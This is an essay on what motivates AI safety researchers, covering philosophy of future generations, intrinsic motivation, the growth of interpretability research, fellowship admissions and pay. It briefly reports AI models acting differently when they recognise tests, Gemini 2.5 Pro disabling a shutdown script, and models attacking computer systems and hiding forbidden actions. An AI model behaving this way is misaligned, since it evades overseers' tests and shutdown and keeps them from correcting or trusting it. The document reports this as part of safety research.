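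Yoshua Bengio, one of the most influential AI researchers of the past three decades, has described how he became concerned. In 2019 he read a draft of a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the danger of losing control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument intellectually but continued his research because he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he first looked for its failures, but within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. By the summer of 2023 he was 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive within 5 to 20 years. He had also concluded that nobody knew how to make AI agents controllable and that he had been helping to build them.

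Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, mentions a grandson of 20 months who is "very present in my thoughts and emotions". He writes that he cannot ignore his empathy for the boy and for the "multitudes" whose lives AI may damage or destroy. The dates suggest that he changed direction because of a new forecast rather than for his grandson's sake. When ChatGPT appeared, the boy was nearly a year old and Bengio was still content with his research. His forecast changed over the following months. Love for the child may have made the new forecast harder to put out of his mind, but it had not led him to change direction while he believed the danger was remote.

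Bengio also had a motive to dismiss the risk, because people want to think that their work does good. He believes this leads researchers to brush aside the possibility that they are contributing to something destructive. He told TIME, in its profile *Yoshua Bengio*, that it was "very challenging psychologically" to realise that his life's work might be catastrophic. A researcher whose reputation depended less on building AI would have less to overcome. Bengio also has more influence than most parents and grandparents, so his share of any reduction in risk may be far larger than one in five million.

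His account mentions the grandson and the multitudes in the same sentence, and there is no way to tell how much each contributed. Such mixed motives are probably typical. A parent who fears for her own child easily imagines other people's children in the same danger, so partial concern can lead to more impartial concern. But it doesn't always, as with the researchers who told Jasmine Sun they wanted a financial stake in AI for their children's sake.

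### Depending on later generations

People without children may still want others to go on living after they die. Scheffler (2012) calls this survival of others the "afterlife", and *The Afterlife* examines our wish for it through two thought experiments. In the doomsday scenario, you will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after you die. Scheffler expects few of us would be indifferent, even though the collision would come too late to affect us. He also doubts that many of us would weigh the end of all joy against the end of all torture before deciding whether to mind.

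Many activities would lose their appeal if humanity were going to die out soon. A cancer researcher would know that a cure might not come in time, and that even an immediate cure would help people only briefly. Her work would seem pointless, although under normal conditions she works cheerfully towards a cure that she does not expect to live to see.

The asteroid also kills the people she loves, which might explain her dismay. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years. Everyone alive can still live out a full life, so nobody loses a loved one early. He still finds it plausible that such a world would be full of apathy and despair. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people in the infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities and see less reason to pursue them. Yet people don't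 treat the fact that everyone now alive will eventually die as a catastrophe. Scheffler infers that in some respects the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival or that of the people we love.

A less flattering explanation is that people in the infertile world might simply be shocked to lose a future they had counted on, or afraid of growing old with nobody to look after them. Scheffler replies that people who had always known they were the last generation would probably lack confidence in their activities from the start. He also thinks that people would not be calm about the end of humanity even if robots could guarantee everyone a comfortable old age. Both replies are plausible, but he admits they are guesses about how people would behave. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, argues that value and meaning might survive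 both scenarios. *Valuing the "afterlife"* (2023) rejects Scheffler's argument as fallacious, and observes that our behaviour suggests we value future generations rather little compared with present ones.

Even if the conjecture is true, it would not by itself explain why anyone would work on AI risk, because it describes how people would lose their motivation if extinction were certain. A cancer researcher told of a 10% chance of extinction still has a 90% chance that later generations will benefit from her work. She has reason to hope that somebody prevents the catastrophe, but she also has reason to continue her research and leave prevention to others.

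Scheffler (2025), in *Meaning and Value Across the Generations*, warns of a "potentially disabling motivational deficit" in our response to threats such as climate change and nuclear proliferation, and suggests that our attachments could supplement our moral motives. According to Greaves, who reviewed his earlier book on the subject, Scheffler faults the broadly utilitarian account of why future generations matter largely because it makes concern for them a matter of duty and sympathy. He adds four other kinds of reason, which he calls reasons of interest, love, valuation and reciprocity.

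On Scheffler's account, valuing something partly means feeling emotions about it and treating its needs as reasons to act, so anyone who values humanity's future already has some motive to protect it. It is unclear how strong that motive is. His best evidence comes from ordinary life, where people maintain traditions, see themselves as custodians of what they inherited and work for nations that will outlast them. This suggests that a person can find it worthwhile to play a small part in a very long project, but it doesn't show that the same attachment would make her leave one such project for another.

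Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, agrees with Scheffler that we can reasonably care more about future humanity than about ourselves. He reads Scheffler as holding that this is because our lives get much of their meaning from contributing to the good of later generations, but argues that our attachment to humanity is the reason. These two motives might lead to different choices. Someone who needs to contribute can do so by teaching history, but a person attached to humanity wants it to survive regardless of who saves it, so she may donate to AI safety without feeling any need to work on it herself.

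Attachment to humanity also affects which outcomes a person tries to prevent. Scheffler considers whether we would be content if another species of persons replaced us. He thinks it might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours, but doubts that it would seem just as good. An impartial longtermist who counts digital minds could welcome a civilisation of happy AIs that had replaced humanity, whereas a person moved by Scheffler's reasons would probably regard it as a disaster.

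### Gratitude and the value of humanity

In *The Precipice*, Ord describes his gratitude for everything that earlier generations built, and says he cannot repay them. When he tried to thank his parents after his daughter was born, they told him to pass it on rather than repay them. He suggests that our duties to future generations may rest on what our ancestors did for us. Extinction would also end projects that no single generation could complete, such as the effort to build a just world, and betray the people who began them.

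Gratitude can certainly move people to act, as when they give money to their old school. Ord's story suggests that he feels gratitude as well as accepting it as a reason. However, he was already a longtermist, so his career cannot show whether gratitude alone would be enough. People can also easily fulfil a debt to the past without working on AI risk, for example by raising children well and teaching them the family's language.

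In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), the philosopher Johann Frick contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. The other, which he favours, is that humanity is valuable for its own sake (it has "final value") and that keeping it going is the appropriate response to this value. Someone can accept Frick's reason while denying that we have any reason to create happy people, but not while holding a strict person-affecting view.

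Frick's argument mainly shows that it is reasonable to work for humanity's survival. It will motivate only people who already care about humanity the way some people care about tigers, wanting the species to survive without wanting as many tigers as possible. They would care a great deal whether humanity survived but little whether the future held ten billion people or a trillion, so they might support Shulman and Thornley's refuges.

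### Meaning, authenticity and weaker duties

The arguments so far give reasons to protect the future. Riedener's *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* instead gives reasons to care less about people in the far future than about people today. He argues against strong longtermism, but still thinks we should do much more for the far future than we do now.

His argument from authenticity begins with a Zen teacher who realises that meditation bores her and that she has never understood the philosophy. He argues that her life is inauthentic because she acts for the sake of something whose value she does not appreciate. People in a million years may enjoy things we cannot imagine enjoying, such as performances in which someone moves magnets around them and they sense the fields. We can want their lives to go well in the abstract, but we cannot appreciate what would make them good. We can mostly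 appreciate what makes life good for people alive today, because we know what friendship and achievement are like.

His argument from meaning compares a sperm donor with the woman who raises the child. Both helped to cause the daughter's happy life, but it adds more meaning to the mother's life than to the donor's because so much of it reflects the mother's care and character. Someone whose investment in AI safety contributes to a marvellous life in a million years is more like the donor, because countless other causes that she could not foresee or control will also have shaped that life.

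Riedener's account may help explain why people who accept strong longtermism often do nothing about it. At 24, Ines found no mistake in the argument for protecting the far future, but she could hardly picture what she would be protecting. By Riedener's standard, nursing would also seem to give a person's life more meaning than most AI safety work, even when the AI work is done for people now alive and saves more lives in expectation. A nurse can see her patients recover. If 5,000 people lower the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that they prevent a catastrophe, and even if they do, nobody will be able to say whose work prevented it.

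Riedener's most relevant example for career choice is Kaya, a rising politician in Eritrea with a talent for improving schools. She could do slightly more good as a management consultant who donated to improve conditions on Chinese factory farms, but she has no connection to China and finds consulting appalling. Riedener thinks it is permissible for her to stay in politics, and that her choice may well be admirable, because she would be acting out of commitment to her fellow Eritreans and not for her own sake. By the same reasoning, someone who cares deeply about AI safety could permissibly stay in it when she could do a little more good elsewhere. Riedener also allows that humanity's flourishing as a species might be a goal we can genuinely appreciate and make our own, but he does not think it could outweigh all our nearer concerns, since its value would not depend on how many people there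 will be.

Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, asks what we owe people in the distant future if they have rights. He calls people who are sufficiently likely to exist "expected persons" and argues that we can wrong them now. Suppose we spend money on trivial benefits for ourselves when it could have prevented terrible climate damage in two thousand years. In his view, we have wronged the people we were prepared to harm, even if a generation in between repairs the damage. He compares this with our duties to the dead, which we can respect or violate though the dead no longer exist.

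However, Floris argues that future people are not yet our moral equals. Being an expected person matters only because being a person matters, just as a chance to educate poor children is valuable only because educating them is. He concludes that being a person is the more valuable property, so people who already have it have stronger rights. When interests are equally weighty, present people come first, so if money meant for future people could instead feed people who are starving now, we should feed them. But a future person's vital interest can outweigh our trivial one, which is why Floris accepts longtermism and rejects strong longtermism. A critic could accept that the *expectation* of a person is worth less than a person and still deny that the person we expect has weaker claims on us.

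The theory applies more clearly to an AI-backed dictatorship lasting centuries, which would violate the rights of people we can expect to exist, than to extinction. This is because Floris does not argue that anyone has a right to come into existence, and the likelier extinction is, the fewer future people we can expect to exist and be wronged. He writes about duty and does not claim that recognising one will make anyone act on it. Many people do little for strangers who are starving today, and they are unlikely to do more out of a weaker duty to people living two thousand years from now.

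## Interest in the research itself

Someone who recognises no duty to people in the distant future and has no particular fear of dying young may still spend ten years on an AI safety problem because she wants to know the answer. Nanda's motivation in 2022 was close to this, as intellectual satisfaction moved him more easily than the argument about risk did. Being around effective altruists also made AI safety feel high-status and far more motivating to him.

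He had another reason for liking interpretability, his own field. Even if he was wrong about the specific disasters he feared, he could be fairly confident that something important was happening in AI and that his research put him in a good place to influence it. His interest depended partly on this belief, and he might have enjoyed the same puzzles less if he had expected AI to have little effect. But the belief assumes much less than longtermism does, and less even than the 1% chance of extinction he asked newcomers to accept.

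By December 2025 Nanda was leading an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and had become more wary of the motive. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) wrote, "Being intellectually satisfying isn't the same as being important". They had noticed their own bias towards exciting, fancy techniques and thought it often led to poor decisions. They still sympathised with colleagues who cared about scientific beauty as well as AI going well, and said people often get much more done when their work excites them.

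### Autonomy, competence and company

The psychologist Edward Deci's 1971 paper *Effects of Externally Mediated Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* describes an experiment in which 24 students worked on a puzzle, assembling blocks into shapes, over three sessions. In each session he left them alone for eight minutes, when they could read magazines or continue with the puzzle. He paid half of them a dollar per shape in the second session only. In the third session, those students spent less of their free time on the puzzle than they had in the first, while the unpaid students did not lose interest.

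Deci and Richard Ryan later developed self-determination theory, which explains when this kind of interest lasts. People need autonomy, the sense that they chose what they do, and competence, the sense that they are making progress. They also need relatedness, or connection with other people. In *Self-Determination Theory and the Facilitation of Intrinsic Motivation, Social Development, and Well-Being*, Ryan and Deci (2000) give relatedness a smaller role in this kind of interest, because people happily do many interesting things alone.

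Many experiments support the theory. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies. Paying people for doing, finishing or doing well at an interesting task reduced the time they later chose to spend on it by about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, while praise increased it by about as much. Payment that did not depend on doing the task had no reliable effect, so an ordinary salary may do little harm. However, most of these experiments lasted minutes or days, so their results may not apply to a career lasting decades.

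If the theory holds over that longer period, a curious researcher will tend to stay where she can choose her questions, get results and have colleagues who care about her work. She might leave if a manager gave her more important but duller tasks. If she had joined to prevent deaths, their importance could make up for some of the dullness.

Scientists also seem willing to accept lower pay for this freedom. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) studied biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts and had several job offers each. He compared the offers each person had received, because the most able scientists can get both high pay and freedom, which would make comparisons between people misleading. Jobs with more room for science, including pursuing and publishing one's own research, paid less. The pattern held among jobs outside universities, but it depended entirely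 on comparing offers made to the same person. It also doesn't prove that the biologists would take less pay for interesting work itself, since publications also build a reputation.

In *What Makes Them Tick?* (2010), Henry Sauermann and Wesley Cohen examined whether such motives affect what people produce. They used a survey of more than 1,700 scientists and engineers with doctorates, who rated the importance of various features of a job. Those who cared more about intellectual challenge and independence applied for more patents, and those who cared more about job security applied for fewer. Working hours explained little of the difference, so interested people apparently worked differently, not just longer. But those who cared more about money also applied for more patents. Patent counts also don't show whether anyone needed the inventions, and whether the work is needed is the main thing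 one would want to know about a safety researcher.

AI companies restrict the freedom that Stern's biologists seemed to value. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through researchers' papers for unflattering implications. He wondered why he should put so much time into a paper if he expected them to block it. Non-profits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research try to offer something closer to academic freedom. A curious person may therefore choose an employer, as well as a topic, for the freedom it allows, though the most advanced models, and often the most urgent problems, are inside the companies.

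### How a field became popular

Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain a neural network in enough detail to identify which parts cause which outputs. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term in 2020 for research on image models. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) explains how the term came to cover two groups of language model researchers.

The older group came from natural language processing, the branch of computer science concerned with human language. By 2016 it was publishing analyses of what networks had learned about grammar, and the workshop it started in 2018 immediately became one of the most popular at the field's conferences. The newer group came from outside that field, and some of its members came from outside machine learning. Many had heard that language models might threaten human existence and that understanding them better could reduce the danger. Both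 groups examined single neurons, looked at which words a model attends to, and trained simple classifiers to read information from its internal states.

Researchers whose work did not depend on believing in a coming catastrophe developed many of the same methods as researchers who feared one, and did so earlier. They would not have called it AI safety work, but anyone who wanted to make AI safer could use their findings. This is probably the best evidence that interest in the research can motivate useful safety work without a moral theory.

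The newer group of mechanistic interpretability researchers grew from a handful to hundreds in five years, according to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, observed that the subject was what most excited people who had not yet started a doctorate. Saphra and Wiegreffe half-jokingly explain that students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "there is free pizza". Charities linked to effective altruism had granted millions of dollars for the subject, and student societies at elite universities discussed it over meals. MATS helped newcomers enter the field. Many of the older researchers then adopted the label.

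Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in interpretability "misguided" and, according to Transformer, attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. His scepticism dates back to at least 2021, when he left interpretability out of a list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety that he published with colleagues.

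If these explanations are right, people work on mechanistic interpretability less purely out of curiosity than it seems. Advisers, grants and pizza would draw people to almost any subject. But they do not rule out real interest, and they may help to produce it. According to self-determination theory, someone who meets a puzzle in a reading group, makes friends there and gets a result within a month has all three things that foster intrinsic motivation. Anthropic's papers also affect which puzzles people meet. After its researchers published promising results with a new technique in 2023, other groups published at least a dozen follow-up papers within about a year. Those researchers could all have been sincerely fascinated, but Anthropic's results would still have influenced what fascinated them. Interpretability also came near the top when AE Studio asked alignment researchers to rate research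 directions.

The enthusiastic newcomers did not always read earlier work. In a technique called activation patching, a researcher copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Nanda's popular guide to the field credited the technique to a 2022 paper, but two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Rediscovering a method can be an excellent way to learn it, and the student enjoys it as much as discovering a new one, but it wastes time for someone worried about how soon dangerous AI will arrive.

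### Sparse autoencoders

Anthropic popularized the sparse autoencoder in 2023. A single neuron in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's activity as a combination of a few items from a very large list. Researchers hope that each item will stand for one concept, and they score the autoencoder by how accurately it reconstructs the original activity and how few items it needs.

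Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on this problem. They found designs with better scores, but they did not know what a better score meant, since nobody knew how small the error had to be for the results to be useful. They judged that they had learned little in the first six months about whether the approach would lead to a readable account of a model's activity.

The team learned more by testing the technique on practical tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built from a sparse autoencoder would perform better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model, but they were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs that a model represents whether it knows any facts about a person. The team concluded that the technique had some value but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into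 it, and gave it a lower priority.

Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 are another example. The rate of bad behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders worked no better for this than a simpler method of finding the pattern.

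Sometimes researchers can explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. The DeepMind team wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through maths problems, would disable a script that was going to shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutting down took priority over the problems, it always complied. A researcher who had joined to study the internal workings of networks might have found this disappointing.

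Nanda, Engels and colleagues accepted that researchers could follow their curiosity, but recommended setting a time limit in advance, often about two weeks, and stepping back every few days to ask what the work had shown. At the end, the researcher should try to use her findings on a task that measures progress towards making advanced AI safe. If she can't find one after a real effort, she should probably move on. They expected people to persist too long.

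Nanda and colleagues also described an exception, Lindsey's team of five, which they considered unusually successful. In 2025 the team's researchers worked much more freely, playing with a model until they understood some odd behaviour and usually finding a use for the result only afterwards. But they were experimenting on one of the most capable models in existence, where almost any odd behaviour might matter. A student who explores a tiny model from 2019 out of curiosity is much less likely to find something important.

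By December 2026 Anthropic had changed course as well. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability researchers had historically aimed to fully understand how networks work. Over the previous year they had turned towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic science. Claude Mythos 5.2 could solve far more without writing down its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so people could rely less on reading that reasoning. Claude and other systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers needed to find out why.

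Lindsey does not cite boredom with the old problem as a reason for changing subject. Nanda's team likewise said they did not mind whether their work still counted as mechanistic interpretability, because their priority was making advanced AI go well. Interest in the research may have motivated these researchers day to day, but they needed some concern about consequences to have a reason to change subject. That concern need not be longtermist, since a model that attacks real computer systems is a problem for people alive now.

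### Whether curiosity spreads the bets

Nobody knows which approach to AI safety will succeed, so it might be sensible to let researchers follow their interests. Different people will try different approaches, and one of them may be right. One reader of the DeepMind post argued that the uses of the most important discoveries are nearly impossible to predict, and that Newton could hardly have planned his mechanics around its applications. Another replied that the same kind of curiosity had driven most of the progress in AI, and so had helped to create the danger.

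The argument for spreading bets is good if people's interests differ. Suppose 100 researchers can choose among ten approaches, and each researcher has a 10% chance of making a workable approach succeed. The figures below give the chance that at least one approach succeeds in two cases. In the first, every approach has a 10% chance of being workable. In the second, one favourite has a 60% chance and the others have 2% each.

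| How the researchers divide | All equally promising | One clear favourite |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 on one approach (the favourite, if there is one) | 10% | 60% |
| 64 on that approach, 4 on each of the others | 34% | 62% |
| 10 on each approach | 49% | 46% |

When nobody can tell which approach is most promising, spreading researchers evenly across the approaches is almost five times as good as crowding them into one. Even when there is a clear favourite, having about a third of the researchers work on something else helps slightly. But curiosity spreads researchers evenly only if their interests are fairly independent, and the history of sparse autoencoders suggests that they often aren't. People who read the same papers and go to the same workshops tend to develop the same tastes. Transformer likewise criticises AI safety research in general for gathering in a few small clusters.

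Choosing by measured usefulness could lead to crowding too. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers who try to understand a model's internals have to compete with easier methods that ignore those internals, so their work continues only if it beats those methods, whether or not it explains anything. If every team applied DeepMind's test, a line of research that needed five years to become useful would be abandoned in the first year.

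Mechanistic interpretability may already provide an example. Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of it is, in Wiblin's words, "probably dead". But in October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, himself included, had misread the evidence that convinced it that networks are hopelessly tangled. Researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer of an early image model. Cammarata reports that after some ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in the model's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He also says that most neurons in far larger models are now understandable.

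Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and he works for Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, took a particular interest in his research while OpenAI and Goodfire were discussing a deal, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Even if Cammarata is right about individual neurons, people may still be unable to work out what a whole network is doing. But he spent many months on a question that much of the field had considered settled, and researchers might never have returned to it if they had judged every project after two weeks.

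Nanda, Engels and colleagues accept most of this. They agree that part of the field should do open-ended science, but disagree among themselves about how large a part. They object that researchers find this work so appealing that there is probably too much of it already, so the next person to join would do more good by doing practical work. They admit that they find it hard to tell how crowded the most ambitious research is. If they are right about the present balance, someone who joins out of curiosity should be a little suspicious when the problem that interests her most also seems the most important.

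In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe considered what would happen if people worried about catastrophe lost faith in mechanistic interpretability. They thought that many researchers might leave and some funding might disappear, but that others would carry on because they wanted to understand the tools they used. Such researchers are useful to a funder who wants to keep an unfashionable approach alive, but a funder who wants them all to switch quickly to building monitors will have to make that work interesting or find people with another motive.

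## Career capital, pay and standing

A researcher who finds building monitors dull may still do it for a good salary, or for the job she hopes to get next. Until recently, AI safety offered little of either. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that most academics used to dismiss the subject as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. She now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

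Someone who began working on AI risk in 2015 was probably not looking for money or prestige. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) uses this reasoning to vouch for his former manager, Evan Hubinger. He writes that Hubinger means what he says about extinction, and points out that Hubinger had been working on the problem long before anyone could make money from language models. That evidence isn't available for someone who joined the field in 2026.

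### What career capital is

80,000 Hours' *Career capital* defines career capital as what helps someone have a bigger impact in the future, including skills, contacts, credentials and financial resources. *Our new series on building skills*, also from 80,000 Hours, adds character to the list and calls savings "runway". 80,000 Hours' advisers reason that a few jobs do far more good than the rest, and that career capital is one of the main ways to get them. They therefore think most young people should put building it ahead of the good they can do straight away.

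Everything on the list except character is as useful to someone who wants a secure income as to someone who wants to prevent extinction. Both have reason to learn how to train large models and to meet the people who hire. They may well take the same first job, and an employer would have trouble telling which motive each of them has.

80,000 Hours used to recommend flexible career capital, which is useful in many kinds of work, to people who were unsure what to do. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page, *Career capital*, says that it has since put less weight on that advice. A person with purely instrumental motives would still want flexible capital, because she could use it elsewhere if AI safety went out of fashion.

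### From a fellowship to a job offer

MATS advertised its ninth cohort in 2025 with the words "Launch your career in AI alignment, governance, and security". Fellows get 12 weeks with an established researcher, plus funding, housing and an office in Berkeley or London. In the previous cohort, 75 of 98 fellows went on to a six-month extension. The advertisement also lists more than 115 papers with over 5,200 citations, and the well-known organisations where former fellows now work. It contains no argument about catastrophe, and the career benefits would be reason enough for an ambitious graduate to apply.

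A fellow's papers probably help her less than her mentor's opinion does. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that organisations had too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they wanted recruits who needed little supervision. They put more trust in a recommendation from a known colleague who had worked with the applicant than in interviews, credentials or publications. Ordinary academic references counted for little, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". During a fellowship, a respected researcher has three months to assess a newcomer and can then give a reference that other employers will believe.

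Some interviewees thought three months was too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. It is presumably also too short to find out what a fellow would do without a reward.

Connections help people get into MATS, as well as helping them afterwards. A reference from an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than any other kind of reference. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* describes a ladder of fellowships that people often climb, starting with introductory courses. But admission is a rather noisy credential. In three MATS cohorts, a coding test predicted who got in but not how highly mentors rated them afterwards.

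### Who applies to MATS

Transformer reported in 2025 that applications to MATS had risen roughly twentyfold in three years. The programme accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first held open applications. By summer 2025 it accepted 4.3%, or about 7% of those who completed every stage, according to a staff member's comment in *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

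The tenth MATS cohort, in summer 2026, attracted 2,203 applicants. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that 1,991 passed the first screen and 804 reached the last stage, where mentors' teams ranked the applicants they wanted. The teams ranked 189, and 126 received offers. *Stream–applicant matching*, also from MATS, shows that 108 accepted.

The website with these figures names no author or publisher, but MATS (2026) almost certainly published it, because it uses five cohorts of applications, mentors' ratings and alumni data to recommend changes to the next intake.

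The number of applicants may have grown for reasons other than careerism. People became more worried about AI over the same years, and someone who cared only about money would probably apply to a company instead. Applications have also become easier to write. The selection analysis found that reviewers were implicitly penalising text that a detection program attributed to AI, and recommended a clearer policy.

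MATS tried to find out whether applicants wanted to work on AI safety "for the right reasons". In *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, MATS reports that applicants ranked various AI risks and were scored from 0 to 100 on how closely they matched a reference ranking. The average was about 69. Among the lowest-scoring fifth of applicants, 3.8% made a team's list, compared with 15.1% of the highest-scoring fifth. A randomly chosen listed applicant outscored a randomly chosen unlisted one about 65% of the time. When applicants were compared instead by how many kinds of AI safety activity they had previously taken part in, the figure was 52.5%, little better than chance.

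The ranking question measures applicants' opinions about risk, not their reasons for applying. The same answer could come from a longtermist, a mother afraid for her children, or a careerist who had read the mentors' papers and worked out what MATS wanted. High scorers may also have done better because they knew the field or were generally more able. The analysis's recommendation to keep the question as a low-effort screen is reasonable, but the question cannot screen for motives.

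In MATS's main research track, the score that decided who reached the last stage was 50% research skills, 35% technical skills and 15% soft skills, with no weight for motives. Chris Ackerman has argued in a memo that MATS should filter more aggressively for commitment to safety. MATS would first need a better test of commitment, one that ambitious people could not easily learn to pass.

### Pay

AI safety work can now pay very well, depending on the employer. Anthropic's advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists a salary starting at $350,000, plus shares in the company. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, promises on its *Careers* page to match the base salaries of the top companies. The salary range in its advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* suggests that it nearly does, and an older METR advertisement,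 *Head of Operations*, offers good pay for non-research work.

Governments pay much less. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives salaries for its middle and junior grades in two job advertisements, *Research Scientist* and *Research Scientist CAST*. In June 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute whose pay is probably close to a university's, advertised a two-year post that paid even less.

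| Employer and post | Advertised yearly pay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment researcher | $350,000–$500,000, plus shares |
| METR, technical staff | $286,000–$503,000 |
| METR, head of operations | $209,000–$276,000 |
| AISI, research scientist, level 4 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| AISI, research scientist, level 3 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| Alan Turing Institute, two-year post | £45,505–£51,465 |

The posts differ in seniority, and salaries are generally higher in San Francisco than in London. Even so, £95,000 is $133,000 at $1.40 to the pound, less than half of METR's minimum salary for technical staff. Doctoral students in computer science are paid the least. Their average stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer.

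The British government already makes an exception to its usual pay for these jobs. A level 4 scientist's basic salary is £42,495, and a "technical talent allowance" at least doubles it. Since AISI still cannot match what the companies pay, it also appeals to applicants' ambition. Its *Careers* page promises them important problems of their own early on, access to models before their release, and work with the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Someone who wants to advise ministers one day might reasonably take the job for that.

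METR can match a company's salary but, as a non-profit, has no shares to give. If a company does well, its shares can become worth more than the salary. Staff usually have to stay for some time before they own their shares.

### Better offers and convincing imitations

High pay brings in people who would otherwise never have considered the field, such as an engineer with a family who already earns $300,000 at a search company. But the skills that qualify her for a safety team also qualify her to make AI more powerful, and the overwhelming majority of roles at the leading companies seem likely to speed up AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). It also reports that some companies have suggested other roles to people who applied for jobs reducing catastrophic risk. Applicants who just want a good job at the company have no reason to turn those roles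 down, unlike applicants who want to prevent a catastrophe.

Employers could respond by paying safety staff more, but the money can create conflicts of interest. Joe Carlsmith, who had spent almost seven years researching AI risk at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025), he put the chance that this kind of technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. A reader asked why he was willing to hold shares in a company whose safety he might have to judge. He replied that the conflict of interest was real, but that he also gave weight to donations, security, later career options and perhaps raising children. He plans to keep the question under review.

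Carlsmith also pointed out that if safety staff had to give up shares without getting cash instead, safety jobs would become less attractive than capabilities work to people who are somewhat interested in safety and also care a lot about money. He thinks many strong AI researchers may fit that description. Paying everyone in cash would avoid the problem, but a company that did so alone might lose recruits to its rivals.

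Another Anthropic employee with shares said their value hardly affected his judgment, because he never thought about it when he argued for costly precautions. A reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to trust his word, and suspected that his colleagues and his stable, high-status job biased him far more. If he is right, abolishing employee shares could leave most of the bias in place.

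Even someone who stays in a safety job may do work that only looks useful. Companies gain from being seen to do safety research, and critics call it safety-washing when the research mainly serves to reassure people. Safety-washing is hard to distinguish from useful research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is an alignment technique that also made chatbots much easier to sell. A former OpenAI researcher told the publication Transformer that claims about how good AI will be were much easier to get approved at the company than claims about its downsides. A researcher who wants promotion in such a company will learn which results please her managers. One who is motivated by fear of AI may also deceive herself about the value of her work, but she at least has a reason to check whether it is useful.

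Outside the companies, ambitious people have to please funders and a fairly small community. Most of the money comes from donors with similar views, and standing depends partly on whom one knows. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a new research team, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knew was "just so much easier" than vetting a stranger. Membership of the AI Alignment Forum, where many researchers publish, requires the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. MATS's ranking question similarly rewards agreement. These incentives can affect even people who aren't cynical, because a newcomer can notice which topics get grants and sincerely come to find them promising.

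Career motives lead ambitious researchers to move to whatever subjects funders support. This is an advantage if the funders are right about what is important, but it draws more people into the wrong work if they are mistaken.

### Joining a frontier company for career capital

80,000 Hours considers the leading AI companies among the best places to gain career capital for AI safety, despite the risks. Their staff work with the most advanced models and meet many of the people who will shape the technology. A newcomer may gain more from this than she could contribute in any junior job, and she has decades to use it. MATS's interviews support part of this argument. Engineers who build safety measures into commercial models must reduce harmful answers without making the models worse at coding or following instructions, and MATS concluded that nobody can study this work outside the companies.

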